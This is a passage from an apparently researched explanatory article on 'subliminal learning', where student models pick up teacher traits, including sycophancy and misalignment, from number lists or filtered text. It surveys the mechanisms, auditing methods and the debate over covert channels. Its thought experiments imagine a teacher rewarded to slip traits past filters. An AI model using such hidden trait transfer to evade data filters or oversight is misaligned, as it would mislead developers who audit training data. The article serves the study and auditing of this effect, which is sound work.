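This is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if JD is zero, which means, to this approximation, the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student is copying. The derivation doesn't depend on what the inputs or outputs are about, which is why noise and meaningless outputs can be enough.

The link to the trait comes from how the teacher was changed. If D was one small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss for classifying digits, then D points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. A student step that points partly along D also lowers that loss a little, even though the student never trains on it. A student trained on a language model's finished text sees only the tokens the teacher sampled, so the argument applies to its average step, not necessarily to the step from every list.

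### An example with two weights

A network with two weights shows how much this leaves open. For an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both copies start with weights (0, 0), and training changes the teacher's weights by D = (1, 2).

The student trains only on the input (1, −1). The teacher's output for this input is 1 − 2 = −1, and the student's is 0. Here J is (1, −1), so JD = −1 and JᵀJD = −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). The inner product with D is −1 + 2 = 1, which is positive, consistent with the theorem. With η = 0.5, the student's weights become (−0.5, 0.5).

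| Input | Teacher's answer | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), used in training | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The student now matches the teacher exactly on the training input. The distance between their weights has also fallen, from √5 ≈ 2.24 to √4.5 ≈ 2.12. The student's answer to (0, 1) has moved closer to the teacher's, but its answer to (1, 1) hasn't changed, and its answer to (1, 0) has moved further from the teacher's. Further training on (1, −1) wouldn't help, because the loss is already zero.

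Scientific American illustrates the theory with pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string in the student towards its place in the teacher "inevitably" pulls other parts closer too. In the two-weight network, only some answers move closer to the teacher's. The theorem applies to the weights taken together and doesn't guarantee how any one behaviour will change, so it is consistent with the Qwen students naming elephants less often after training on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants.

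The step must also be small. With η = 1.5, the student would move in the same direction but overshoot to (−1.5, 1.5), and its distance from the teacher would grow to √6.5 ≈ 2.55.

The shared starting point also matters. If the student had started at (−3, 0) instead, its output on the training input would be −3, below the teacher's −1, so training would raise its output by moving its weights along (1, −1). The inner product of that direction with D is 1 − 2 = −1, so copying the teacher would move the student against the change made by the teacher's training.

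### From one step to thousands

Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the starting weights it shared with the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the square in the derivation then breaks down, because the weights drift and the effects of different training images mix. They argue that part of the square survives and keeps moving the student in the right direction.

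Kitkana and Arora tested this in the digit experiment. At each step they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve its recognition of real digits. The two were aligned on 78 per cent of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They then repeated the training, removing the part of each step that aligned with the digit gradient. The student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 per cent, about the same as guessing. In this small network, a slight alignment that persists over many steps accounts for nearly all of what the student learned about digits.

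The theorem fits the owl experiment less well because it concerns a teacher whose weights have changed slightly, whereas GPT-4.1 got its preference for owls from a prompt, which left its weights unchanged. For the argument to apply, some small change to the weights would have to affect the outputs in much the same way as the prompt. There is some evidence for this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that adding one fixed vector to a model's activations reproduces much of such a prompt's effect, and adding such a vector is equivalent to changing a layer's biases. Cloud and colleagues also obtained transfer from teachers that had acquired their trait by fine-tuning, which does change the weights, though over many steps and not always by a small amount.

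## How the transfer works and when it fails

The theorem about one gradient step explains why a student's weights tend to move towards its teacher's. It doesn't explain how a liking for cats changes a model's choice of three-digit numbers, or why Qwen students pick up a liking for cats but not for dolphins. Researchers have looked for explanations in the number lists, the models' activations, the fine-tuning method and the output layer.

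### Numbers tied to animals

In 2025 Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that some number tokens are "entangled" with animal tokens, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A language model computes each token's score, or logit, as the inner product of that token's weights u with the model's final activations h. In Qwen2.5-7B, h has 3,584 entries but the vocabulary has over 150,000 tokens, so the model can't adjust every logit independently, which could explain the entanglement.

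Suppose the weights for "owl" and "087" each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.3. If a prompt moves h by 2 in the direction of "owl", the logit for "owl" rises by 2 and the logit for "087" by 0.6, which multiplies the odds of "087" against an unaffected token by about 1.8. The owl-loving teacher then writes 087 more often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to say "owl". Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) mention in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that prompting a model with 087 can make it favour owls, which is one sign of such a link.

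Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. According to Blank and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and coauthors still saw transfer after removing the entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues also point out that a student taught to like cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, although a general boost to the word should make that answer more likely too.

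*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several ways of predicting which teacher traits would affect which student answers. In twelve sets of experiments with Qwen, measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44 with the actual transfer. A measure based on the teacher's activations did better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. The comparison may somewhat understate how well entanglement predicts transfer, because Qwen splits two-digit numbers into two tokens, and the entanglement measures did better when the teacher's output consisted of single-token symbols.

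Schrodi and coauthors traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. After "412, 5", for example, a cat-loving teacher might predict a 3 and an owl-loving teacher a 7. Brockers and colleagues put the share of such tokens at around 5 per cent. When Schrodi and coauthors excluded divergence tokens from the student's loss, the transfer mostly disappeared. Teachers that predict the same most likely digit can still give it different probabilities, but those smaller differences apparently contribute little to the transfer.

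The best way to sample these digits varies by trait. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred best when it chose more randomly. They suggest that always writing the most likely token conveys a confident prediction well but doesn't show when the prediction is evenly split between two digits.

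*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes that training on numbers can change a student's animal preferences because features inside the network overlap, sharing directions in its activations. In two toy versions of the experiment, suppressing this overlap also suppressed the transfer. The evidence from a language model was weaker. A teacher's number lists activated features that control lists did not, but these features were related to animals no more often than those in the control.

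### A vector that the student learns

Blank and colleagues have tested the most detailed account, in which the student learns a steering vector. They compare activations h, averaged over many requests for numbers:

v(teacher) = average of [h(original model, cat prompt) − h(original model, neutral prompt)]

v(student) = average of [h(student, neutral prompt) − h(original model, neutral prompt)]

The teacher's vector measures the effect of the prompt, and the student's measures the effect of fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector moved closer and closer to the teacher's direction. For control students, the cosine between their vectors and the teacher's stayed at about 0.1.

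This alignment could be a side effect of whatever really transmits the preference, so Blank and colleagues also intervened on the vectors:

| Intervention (Blank and colleagues) | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher's vector to a model with no cat prompt, and have it write the numbers | Students acquire the preference |
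| Reset the trained student's activations along its own vector to their original values | More than half of the effect disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the original model, without fine-tuning | The model names the animal much more often |

The tests gave similar results when the teacher wrote computer code or paraphrased ordinary text. The evidence is stronger for the teacher's vector than for the student's, because part of the student's preference survived without its vector. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything.

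In their account, numbers can carry a preference for cats because the vector that makes a model talk about cats also shifts its probabilities for digits, in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes any talk of cats but leaves the shifted digits. A student made from the same model can lower its loss by learning a vector that shifts the digits in the same way, and this vector also makes it talk about cats. A different model would need a different vector to shift the digits in the same way. When Blank and colleagues took a trait's vector from OLMo, another open model, and added it to OLMo's activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

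Students learned even random vectors from teachers steered with them, but didn't acquire a recognisable trait. Learning the vector and showing the trait are therefore separate steps, which may be why some animal preferences fail to transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original Qwen named the animal when they added the teacher's vector, and how often a student named it after training on that teacher's numbers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. With raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never made the model name the animal, and the students didn't acquire the preference either. Peacocks were an exception, because steering worked well but the preference transferred only when training made ten passes through the data instead of two.

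A developer who suspects a particular trait could therefore test how well a model can be steered toward it before training a student. But the correlation is far from perfect, and the developer has to know which trait to test. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* calls the effect "very brittle" because changing any one of many experimental settings can remove it. It also reports no known reliable way to predict which traits a training run will pass on.

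#### The choice of optimiser

One such setting is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent, used in the earlier examples, multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. The popular optimiser Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have steady gradients of 100 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves them by about the same amount.

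Blank and colleagues found that the gradient from a cat-loving teacher's numbers has only a small component along the teacher's vector. With plain gradient descent, the student learned to predict the numbers about as well as with Adam but didn't acquire the preference for cats. They traced this failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients dominated training. When they froze the 10% of weights whose gradients Adam scaled down most, and scaled the gradients of the rest equally, the preference transferred.

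Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning the training settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Cloud and colleagues' digit network also learned with plain gradient descent. Adam therefore seems to help language models pick up a weak signal among stronger ones, but it isn't necessary for every kind of subliminal learning.

### Why it takes so many lists

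Students usually need 10,000 or more number lists to acquire a preference. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, considered two possible reasons. A few hundred lists might not contain enough information to identify the trait, or they might contain enough, but the randomness of the sampled digits might obscure it.

To find out which, they steered a teacher with a known vector Δ and let the student learn only a single vector, so they could compare the two directly. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered Δ almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while students trained on the sampled digits fell well short even with tens of thousands. So in this setting, a few hundred lists are varied enough to identify the trait, and most of the extra data averages out sampling noise.

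The noise does so much damage because some parts of Δ hardly affect the numbers. The first gradient step points along FΔ rather than Δ, where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction of the activations affects the predicted digits. If λ is the strength of this effect in one direction and η the learning rate, then without noise the share of Δ recovered in that direction after k steps is

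1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

Suppose η = 1 and Δ has a component of 1 in each of two directions, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. The first training step recovers all of the first component but only 1 per cent of the second. Recovery of the second component reaches 63 per cent after 100 steps and 99 per cent after 500. With sampled digits, long training also magnifies the random error, whose variance in each direction approaches 1/(Nλ) for N training tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the typical error is about 0.03 in the first direction but 0.32 in the second. Reducing the error in the second direction to 0.03 takes 100,000 tokens.

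Longer training on a small dataset can therefore move the student's vector further from the teacher's. With 500 lists, the two were closest after 100 steps and then drifted apart. With 8,000 lists, the match kept improving until step 880. Chen and colleagues also found that sampling new replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as adding new requests, which fits the view that noise was the main problem. They did not test whether the explanation holds in the more usual arrangement, where students are trained with LoRA on the outputs of prompted teachers. The changes in those students may be larger and more complicated.

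### Whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the transfer of preferences depends on low-rank fine-tuning with LoRA. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

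A student could learn to predict the teacher's numbers by memorising which digits tend to follow which, or by making a general change that also carries the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues suggest that LoRA leads the student to the general change at certain ranks. In their experiments below rank 64, a single direction in the learned LoRA update was enough to reproduce most of the effect.

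In July 2026, *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) contradicted the strongest version of the earlier claim, that transfer requires LoRA. It reported transfer at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. One success with full fine-tuning is enough to show that LoRA isn't essential. LoRA may still make transfer easier, since it succeeded under settings where full fine-tuning failed.

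Results from commercial models can't settle the matter. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results from GPT models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. The results fit Nief and colleagues' account if the service uses LoRA, but count against it if the service adjusts all the weights. Outsiders can't check which it uses by changing the rank.

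#### A preference that depends on the prompt

The transfer can also depend on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained each student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with this prompt, an empty one, or one that called the model ChatGPT, then tested it with all three. Before fine-tuning, the model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers. The table shows the figures for students trained at rank 32.

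| Prompt in training (Nief and colleagues) | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The large effects appear only where the training and test prompts match. The Qwen-trained and empty-trained students scored about the same when tested with the ChatGPT prompt, so those scores probably reflect the test prompt more than the training. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from everyday use could easily miss an acquired preference.

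Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA additions on and off at individual tokens to find which ones the preference depended on. With the default prompt, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little. With an empty prompt, the effect depended on the formatting markers around each conversation turn.

The word "Qwen" seems to trigger the signal without being part of it. When Nief and colleagues copied activations from a student with the preference into the original model, which was running with the ChatGPT prompt, the original model showed the preference too. Copying activations worked at many positions in the text. The result fits the steering account if fine-tuning trains the early layers to add a vector whenever they process a token that was present throughout training.

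#### When the data carry a trait that the student doesn't learn

Blank and colleagues attribute many failures to a trait that steers poorly, but sometimes the cause seems to be the student's training. Zhao and Zhong found that the effects of teacher traits formed similar patterns across five open models, including Llama, which usually shows little change in its favourite animal. Hu and colleagues used their text-recovery method on number lists from several models. It often produced a prompt naming the right animal even when a student trained on the same lists barely changed its preference.

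They reasoned that such a student might need a better way to store the equivalent of a prompt. In one test, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and evaluation, which gave fine-tuning more fixed positions to use. In another, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each input token into a vector. Both changes strengthened the transfer and produced it in Llama models that had shown little sign of it. Training the output table, which has the same number of weights, had less effect than training the embeddings.

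These results make it risky to treat a failed transfer as evidence that a dataset is harmless, because the same lists might transmit the trait to a student trained differently.

### Compatible output layers

Brockers and colleagues used the digit experiment to test which weights the teacher and student have to share. They gave the student new random starting weights in all its hidden layers but kept the teacher's starting weights in the output layer. The student still learned to recognise digits from noise, provided it had enough extra outputs to match. It also learned when it had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and even when it was a convolutional network and the teacher was not.

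A small example shows why the output layer matters. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the network computes two extra outputs, h₁ and h₁ + h₂. For one noise image, the teacher's units are 3 and 2, so its outputs are 3 and 5. A student with the same output weights can match these outputs only if its own units are also 3 and 2, however its earlier layers produce those values. But if the student's outputs are h₂ and h₁ + h₂, it will match the teacher's outputs with units of 2 and 3. The two values are then swapped, so the weights that convert the units into digits will be applied to the wrong values.

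This doesn't contradict Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough to move the student in the teacher's direction for one small step, not that it is necessary. Over a whole training run, a shared start isn't always enough. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the student began with all the teacher's starting weights, but its accuracy still collapsed, mainly because its output weights drifted during training. A student with a much wider first hidden layer than the teacher's could also fail, because it memorised the teacher's outputs on particular noise images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

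The student's accuracy also depended on the amount of noise data. With one extra output and millions of noise images, the student reached about 83 per cent accuracy. With only 1,000 images in each pass through the data, accuracy levelled off at about 29 per cent, however many extra outputs there were.

Brockers and colleagues expect a similar rule to apply to language models, but they haven't tested it. The weights for number tokens would correspond to the extra outputs, and the weights for animal tokens to the digit outputs. If the rule holds, two models with different hidden layers but compatible vocabularies could pass traits to each other. The two groups of weights are less separate than in the digit network, because a language model uses the same output layer for numbers and animals.

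One known case of transfer between differently named models fits either explanation. In a summary published by Anthropic, Cloud and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o can pass animal preferences to each other through numbers, and suggest that both were probably trained from the same saved set of weights (checkpoint). If so, both their hidden layers and their output layers started with the same weights, and either could explain the transfer. A better test would keep a language model's output layer and retrain everything else from a new random start.

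### Between model families

Other researchers have transferred attitudes between models from different companies, using ordinary-looking text instead of numbers. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Andrew Draganov and coauthors, who found that this is possible when the teacher answers requests on many subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan.

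It is doubtful that such text is unrelated to the trait. A teacher that admires Catholicism might mention ritual, charity or old buildings slightly more often when answering an open-ended question. Each answer could seem reasonable, and a filter that removes every mention of the Church would leave these associations. Another company's model could learn the trait from them because it associates the same subjects with Catholicism. Training on text from a teacher that admired Stalin also sometimes produced a student that admired Lenin instead, as one would expect if the text conveyed a general theme.

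A trait can even pass through text that no biased teacher wrote. Ishaq Aden-Ali and coauthors devised a method for selecting examples from existing preference data, in which each example consists of a question with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method gives each example the score

[log p(preferred | trait prompt) − log p(rejected | trait prompt)] − [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]

where p is the probability that a model gives to an answer. If the trait prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and that of the rejected one by 1, the score is 2. The researchers keep the examples with the highest scores, after adjusting for length.

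Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model and a prompt describing a sycophantic assistant to select 25,000 examples from 740,000. Training on these examples made that model and four unrelated ones more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. Examples selected with a prompt describing a misaligned assistant had a corresponding effect. The selected examples appear unrelated to the trait, but their link to it can't be specific to the OLMo model's weights, because the other models also acquired the trait.

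Ordinary text can carry weak associations that many models share, whereas a number list mostly carries quirks of the model that wrote it. This difference resembles Nakkiran's distinction between shared and model-specific patterns in images. A single dataset could contain both kinds of pattern, so successful transfer to another model family shows only that some of the signal is shared.

### A topic or a preference

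Most experiments use teachers with a liking for something, so they can't show whether the student acquires the liking or just becomes more likely to mention the subject. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named the cat in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 per cent for the original model. Whether the teacher hated or loved cats therefore made little difference to how often its students named the cat.

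Other traits gave a different result. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite in 9 per cent of answers, and students of owl-hating teachers never did. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65 per cent for students of loving teachers and 3 per cent for students of hating teachers. Even for these traits, students of hating teachers gave the hated thing a higher probability than the original model did, though seldom one high enough to make it their answer.

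This may be partly because the loving and hating prompts both told the teacher to think about the animal all the time, so the vectors they produced probably had much in common. Whether the student also learns the attitude may depend on how well the numbers carry the difference between the two vectors. Two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named the cat as an animal they hated, but the third did so in 60 per cent of its answers.

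Amjith and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends to images. They trained a model that processes both text and images, using only numbers as training data. Its internal representations of unrelated photographs shifted towards the teacher's subject, whether the teacher loved or hated it. When they used the student to interpret captions for an image generator, captions that mentioned a favourite or cute animal produced more cats. A student that had learned a colour made almost no difference to the colours in the pictures.

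The steering account can explain this difference. The researchers reproduced the shift in representations and the extra cats by adding one constant vector to the original model's activations. Further tests showed that a change spread evenly over a caption can alter which animal the generator draws. Such a change has little effect on the colour of a dress, which depends mainly on the token "dress".

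#### Neighbouring traits

A student may also learn something close to the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong measured this by training a student for each teacher trait z and calculating how much more likely it became to give each possible answer z′:

SL(z, z′) = average of log [p(z′) after training / p(z′) before training]

The average is over several questions, such as different ways of asking for a favourite colour. SL measures ordinary subliminal learning when z and z′ are the same. When they differ, it shows, for example, whether a teacher that loves emerald also makes its student more likely to say "green".

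Transfer was stronger between similar colours, animals and cities than between dissimilar ones. The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in 24.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance with 30 possible answers.

The early stages of training were less specific. Before training, Qwen overwhelmingly preferred blue. After 43 steps, blue had become less likely for students of 29 of the 30 colour-loving teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. Differences between the students then grew. With a vermilion-loving teacher, red, scarlet and vermilion at first gained by similar amounts, but by the end red had gained 10.89 in natural-log probability compared with a control student, and vermilion only 0.16. These gains correspond to a typical probability about 54,000 times higher for "red" and 1.2 times higher for "vermilion".

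Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine as their favourite animal, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. Tests that count only exact matches can therefore record a near miss as a failure.

### Reading the trait from the weights

A student's answers are not the only place to look for an acquired trait. Hu and colleagues recover it from the training data, and Amjith and colleagues developed a "weight lens" that looks for it in the changes that LoRA made to the student's weights. For each candidate word w, they estimate a direction τ in the original model's activations by comparing phrases that end in that word with phrases that end in others. They then calculate

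s(w) = Σ ||τᵀΔW||²

where ΔW is the addition LoRA has learned for one weight matrix, and the sum covers the matrices that write directly to the model's main stream of activations. A high score means that the additions have a large effect in the direction of the word.

Amjith and colleagues applied the lens to 30 students, each with one of six animal or colour traits, and ranked 12,688 English words. The correct word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, the first word was close to the trait, with "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for a teal one. The students' answers were less informative. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen during training, the trait came first for only five students, while the lens put it first for 25.

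The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared each student's scores with those of ten control students trained on neutral numbers. This separated the two groups almost perfectly. An auditor would need the original weights, the student's weights and suitable control students. Hu and colleagues' method needs the training data and a model whose weights are available. Both studies mainly used data designed to transmit a single known trait. A dataset with several weak traits would be harder to audit, because one recovered prompt may describe only the most prominent effect.

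## Whether trait transfer is a hidden code, and what was new

The weight lens finds "kitten" in a student trained only on numbers, which can look like evidence that the teacher sent the student a message about cats. Some readers drew this conclusion within days of the original study's release in July 2025. Schneier (2025), in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*, posted the abstract on a security blog, where one commenter called the effect "very convoluted steganography", with the base model as the key. Another thought that anyone who knew some information theory should have expected it.

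### The argument that it is communication

Spelled out, the first commenter's argument has four premises:

1. The number lists carry information about the teacher's trait.
2. A particular receiver, a student with the same base model, extracts that information.
3. People who read the lists cannot see it.
4. Anything that meets these three conditions is covert communication.

The commenter left the fourth premise unstated, but it is the hardest one to defend.

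The first premise holds, because students of a cat-loving teacher and of a control teacher end up with different preferences. Lecture notes from MIT describe such experiments as eliciting or amplifying tendencies the model already had, instead of transmitting entirely new information. The base model can already describe an owl and answer a question about favourite animals, and picking one of 30 equally likely animals takes only log₂30 ≈ 4.9 bits. But many ordinary messages also select among options the recipient already understands. For example, someone can nod to choose between two plans without explaining either. The notes' description also fits the digit experiment poorly, because that student started from random weights and had no ability to recognise digits for the teacher to bring out.

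The second premise needs two corrections. The receiver may not need a shared base model, since the students in Brockers and colleagues' digit experiments needed only compatible output layers. They also report that the original study achieved transfer between different architectures, but only by first distilling the teacher into the student.

The word "extracts" is also a problem. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's lists in a model's prompt, the model didn't take on the preference. The lists work only as training data, so the receiver is a model plus a training procedure that somebody else runs. The model learns from the lists without decoding a message in them, much as someone can pick up an accent from a friend's speech.

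The third premise holds only for people who read the lists without analysing them. Suppose a trait raises the frequency of the digit 7 from 10 to 10.5 per cent. A list of 30 digits will then contain 3.15 sevens on average instead of 3, give or take 1.6, and nobody could notice the difference. In 10,000 such lists, the expected number of sevens rises from 30,000 to 31,500, give or take about 160, and anyone who counted them and compared the total with control lists would see the difference at once. The real differences are subtler, because they depend on the preceding digits, but Hu and colleagues still recovered the right animal with the help of a model's weights.

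### What a signal needs

Biologists have had similar trouble with the word "communication". *Why language really is not a communication system* criticizes books on animal communication for often leaving the term undefined and relying on a vague notion of information transfer. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, uses a stricter definition. A signal must have evolved because of its effect on other organisms, and it must work because those organisms evolved to respond to it. A predator's height is only a cue, because other animals respond to it as a sign of danger but predators did not evolve to be tall in order to affect them. Smit calls the opposite case coercion and gives the example of a push, which serves to move another animal that has no evolved response to being pushed.

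If training takes the place of evolution, the owl lists don't even qualify as a cue. No gradient step changed the teacher's numbers because of their effect on a student. Training rewarded the student for predicting the numbers, and its preference for owls was a side effect. One could argue that gradient descent shapes students to absorb whatever regularities their data contain, which would make the lists a cue. But they would still have no sender in the sense that matters to Smit.

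The teacher and student didn't settle on a convention either, because the teacher finishes writing before the student starts to learn. In Hanabi, by contrast, each agent's habits develop in response to its partner's.

The best reply to both objections is that a code needs only a reader, as with the mercury in a thermometer. A shared base model also gives two models a common mapping, out of many possible ones, just as a shared training history does for two Hanabi agents. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that these mappings are largely arbitrary. Its researchers added random noise to every weight matrix in a model and then ran the usual experiment. The noise hardly changed the model's preferences but substantially strengthened the transfer, in two architectures. Random noise has no meaning, so any links it creates between owls and numbers are presumably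 accidents that only copies of the noisy model share.

This reply succeeds, but it doesn't prove enough to support the argument, because the owl lists can be in a private code without anyone using the code to communicate. Similarly, two people who own the same edition of a dictionary could send each other words as page and line numbers, but owning the same edition doesn't mean that either of them has sent anything.

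### What makes a channel covert

A further objection is that nothing rewarded the teacher for hiding the trait, but the meaning of "covert" in computer security doesn't require such a reward. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from leaking a customer's data to the program's owner. The program could hide data in a file or in the customer's bill, or it could vary how heavily it used the computer so that another program could read the data from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because it was "not intended for information transfer at all".

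The intention in question is that of the computer system's designer. The leaking program in Lampson's example varies its workload to send data, so it isn't a precedent for a sender with no purpose. A later definition comes closer to being one. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US government, builds on an official standard under which a covert channel lets a process transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy. Whether a channel is covert therefore depends on the policy. A message between two programs violates a policy that forbids all contact between them, but the same message may be legitimate under a policy that allows messages to programs with higher clearance.

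By that standard, number lists from a misaligned teacher form a covert channel if the developer prohibits passing the misalignment to the student. Lists from a teacher that prefers owls do not, at least in a laboratory where the researchers hope the student will pick up the preference.

The fourth premise is therefore not true in general. Trait transfer involves a hidden signal in a private code, and in some settings it is a covert channel in the security sense. But it isn't covert signalling or steganography, because nobody meant to conceal a message and training didn't reward concealment. Buscemi and colleagues similarly treat covert communication between agents as related to subliminal learning, but reserve the term "covert communication" for coordination that emerges from interaction.

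The table compares the owl lists with the main earlier cases.

| Case | Information carried | Who can read it | What produced it | Was hiding rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints in Hanabi | What the partner should play | The training partner, and strangers only in part | A shared score | No |
| CycleGAN's maps | Details of the photograph | The partner network; nobody tested others | A penalty for inexact reconstruction | Indirectly, because maps had to look real |
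| Alice's messages to Bob | 16 chosen bits | Bob, who has the key | Rewards for Bob's success and Eve's failure | Yes, but only hiding the meaning |
| Faint textures in photographs | The class of the object | Many separately trained classifiers | Nothing; they come with the data | No |
| Nakkiran's altered photographs | A false class | The attacked network and very few others | An attacker's search | The attacker limited the visible change |
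| Numbers sent by GPT-4o agents (Buscemi and colleagues) | Possibly nothing | Unknown | An instruction to communicate | No |
| Owl lists | The teacher's preference | Students with the same base model, through training | Nothing beyond the teacher's prompt | No |

The owl lists are about as private as a Hanabi hint, but producing them took no more pressure than producing the textures in a photograph. Nakkiran's photographs come closest to combining these two properties because they depend on the weights of one network that had no partner, but an attacker had to search for them.

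### The word "subliminal"

Some of the confusion comes from the name "subliminal learning". Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025) calls "subliminal" somewhat misleading, because in psychology it refers to stimuli that people could normally interpret but that fall below the threshold of conscious perception. A word flashed on a screen too briefly to notice becomes readable if it is shown for longer, but looking at a number list for longer doesn't reveal the trait. In a Hacker News discussion, *Subliminal learning*, a commenter objected that the word implies models have some behaviours consciously available to them and others not. The 2026 paper proposes the name "non-semantic distillation", which avoids both problems.

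"Subliminal" also has an older technical meaning that fits rather better. Gustavus Simmons, who devised the prisoners' problem, used it in 1983 for a channel hidden inside a legitimate one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives as background the monitoring of a nuclear test-ban treaty, in which a host country lets encrypted reports pass only if it can decrypt them and check that they contain only the agreed message. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and reports encrypted with either decrypt to the same text. The sender uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host reads the whole report and correctly finds nothing hidden in its text, but a receiver who knows both keys can tell which one the sender used.

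A developer who inspects number lists is much like the host, and the base model corresponds to the secret keys. But Simmons's sender and receiver set up their channel on purpose and can send any bit they like. With the owl lists, someone chose the teacher's prompt, but nobody otherwise chose what the lists would carry.

### Three thought experiments

#### A teacher with a reward

Suppose a developer rewards the teacher for making its student like owls. The teacher writes lists, a fresh student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the share of the student's answers that are "owl". At first the lists contain only accidental traces of the teacher's preference, as they do now. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever traces raise that share most.

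Smit describes a similar process in animals. Bared teeth predicted that a dog was about to bite, so animals that noticed them could flee or threaten back. Selection on both senders and receivers then turned the bared teeth into a threat display. In the thought experiment, however, the reward acts only on the sender, so by Smit's definition the result would be coercion, like the push. For the lists to become a signal, the student would also have to gain by responding, as it would if both models were rewarded for naming the same animal.

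The developer wouldn't need to reward hiding separately. If the number filter stays in place, a list that contains the word "owl" never reaches the student, so the teacher can get a reward only through hidden traces. This would be covert signalling. Yet any one of the rewarded teacher's lists could be identical to a list from a teacher with no reward. A list is part of a covert signal because of how it was produced, and nobody can tell that from the list alone. The difference between the two teachers would matter in practice, because a rewarded teacher could adapt to a new filter.

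#### A message for a copy

The owl result shows that published text can influence a copy of the model that wrote it if the copy later trains on that text. It doesn't show that two running copies can communicate secretly. The model that wrote the numbers could not tell which ones went with the trait, and putting the lists in a prompt didn't pass the preference on. After the blogger thezvi discussed the result in *AI #127*, a reader went further than this evidence allows, concluding that two instances of one model can communicate steganographically and that text published from a private conversation might leak other parts of it.

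The influence through training could still build up. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter thought this unlikely because developers wouldn't normally start a new generation of models from the old one's weights. Another, gwern, replied that how far traits would transfer was an open question. He suggested that models trained on one another's outputs might form "lineages", in which harmless-looking token choices pull later models towards an earlier one's traits but don't have this effect on models outside the lineage. This is speculation, and it would require successive models to keep compatible weights.

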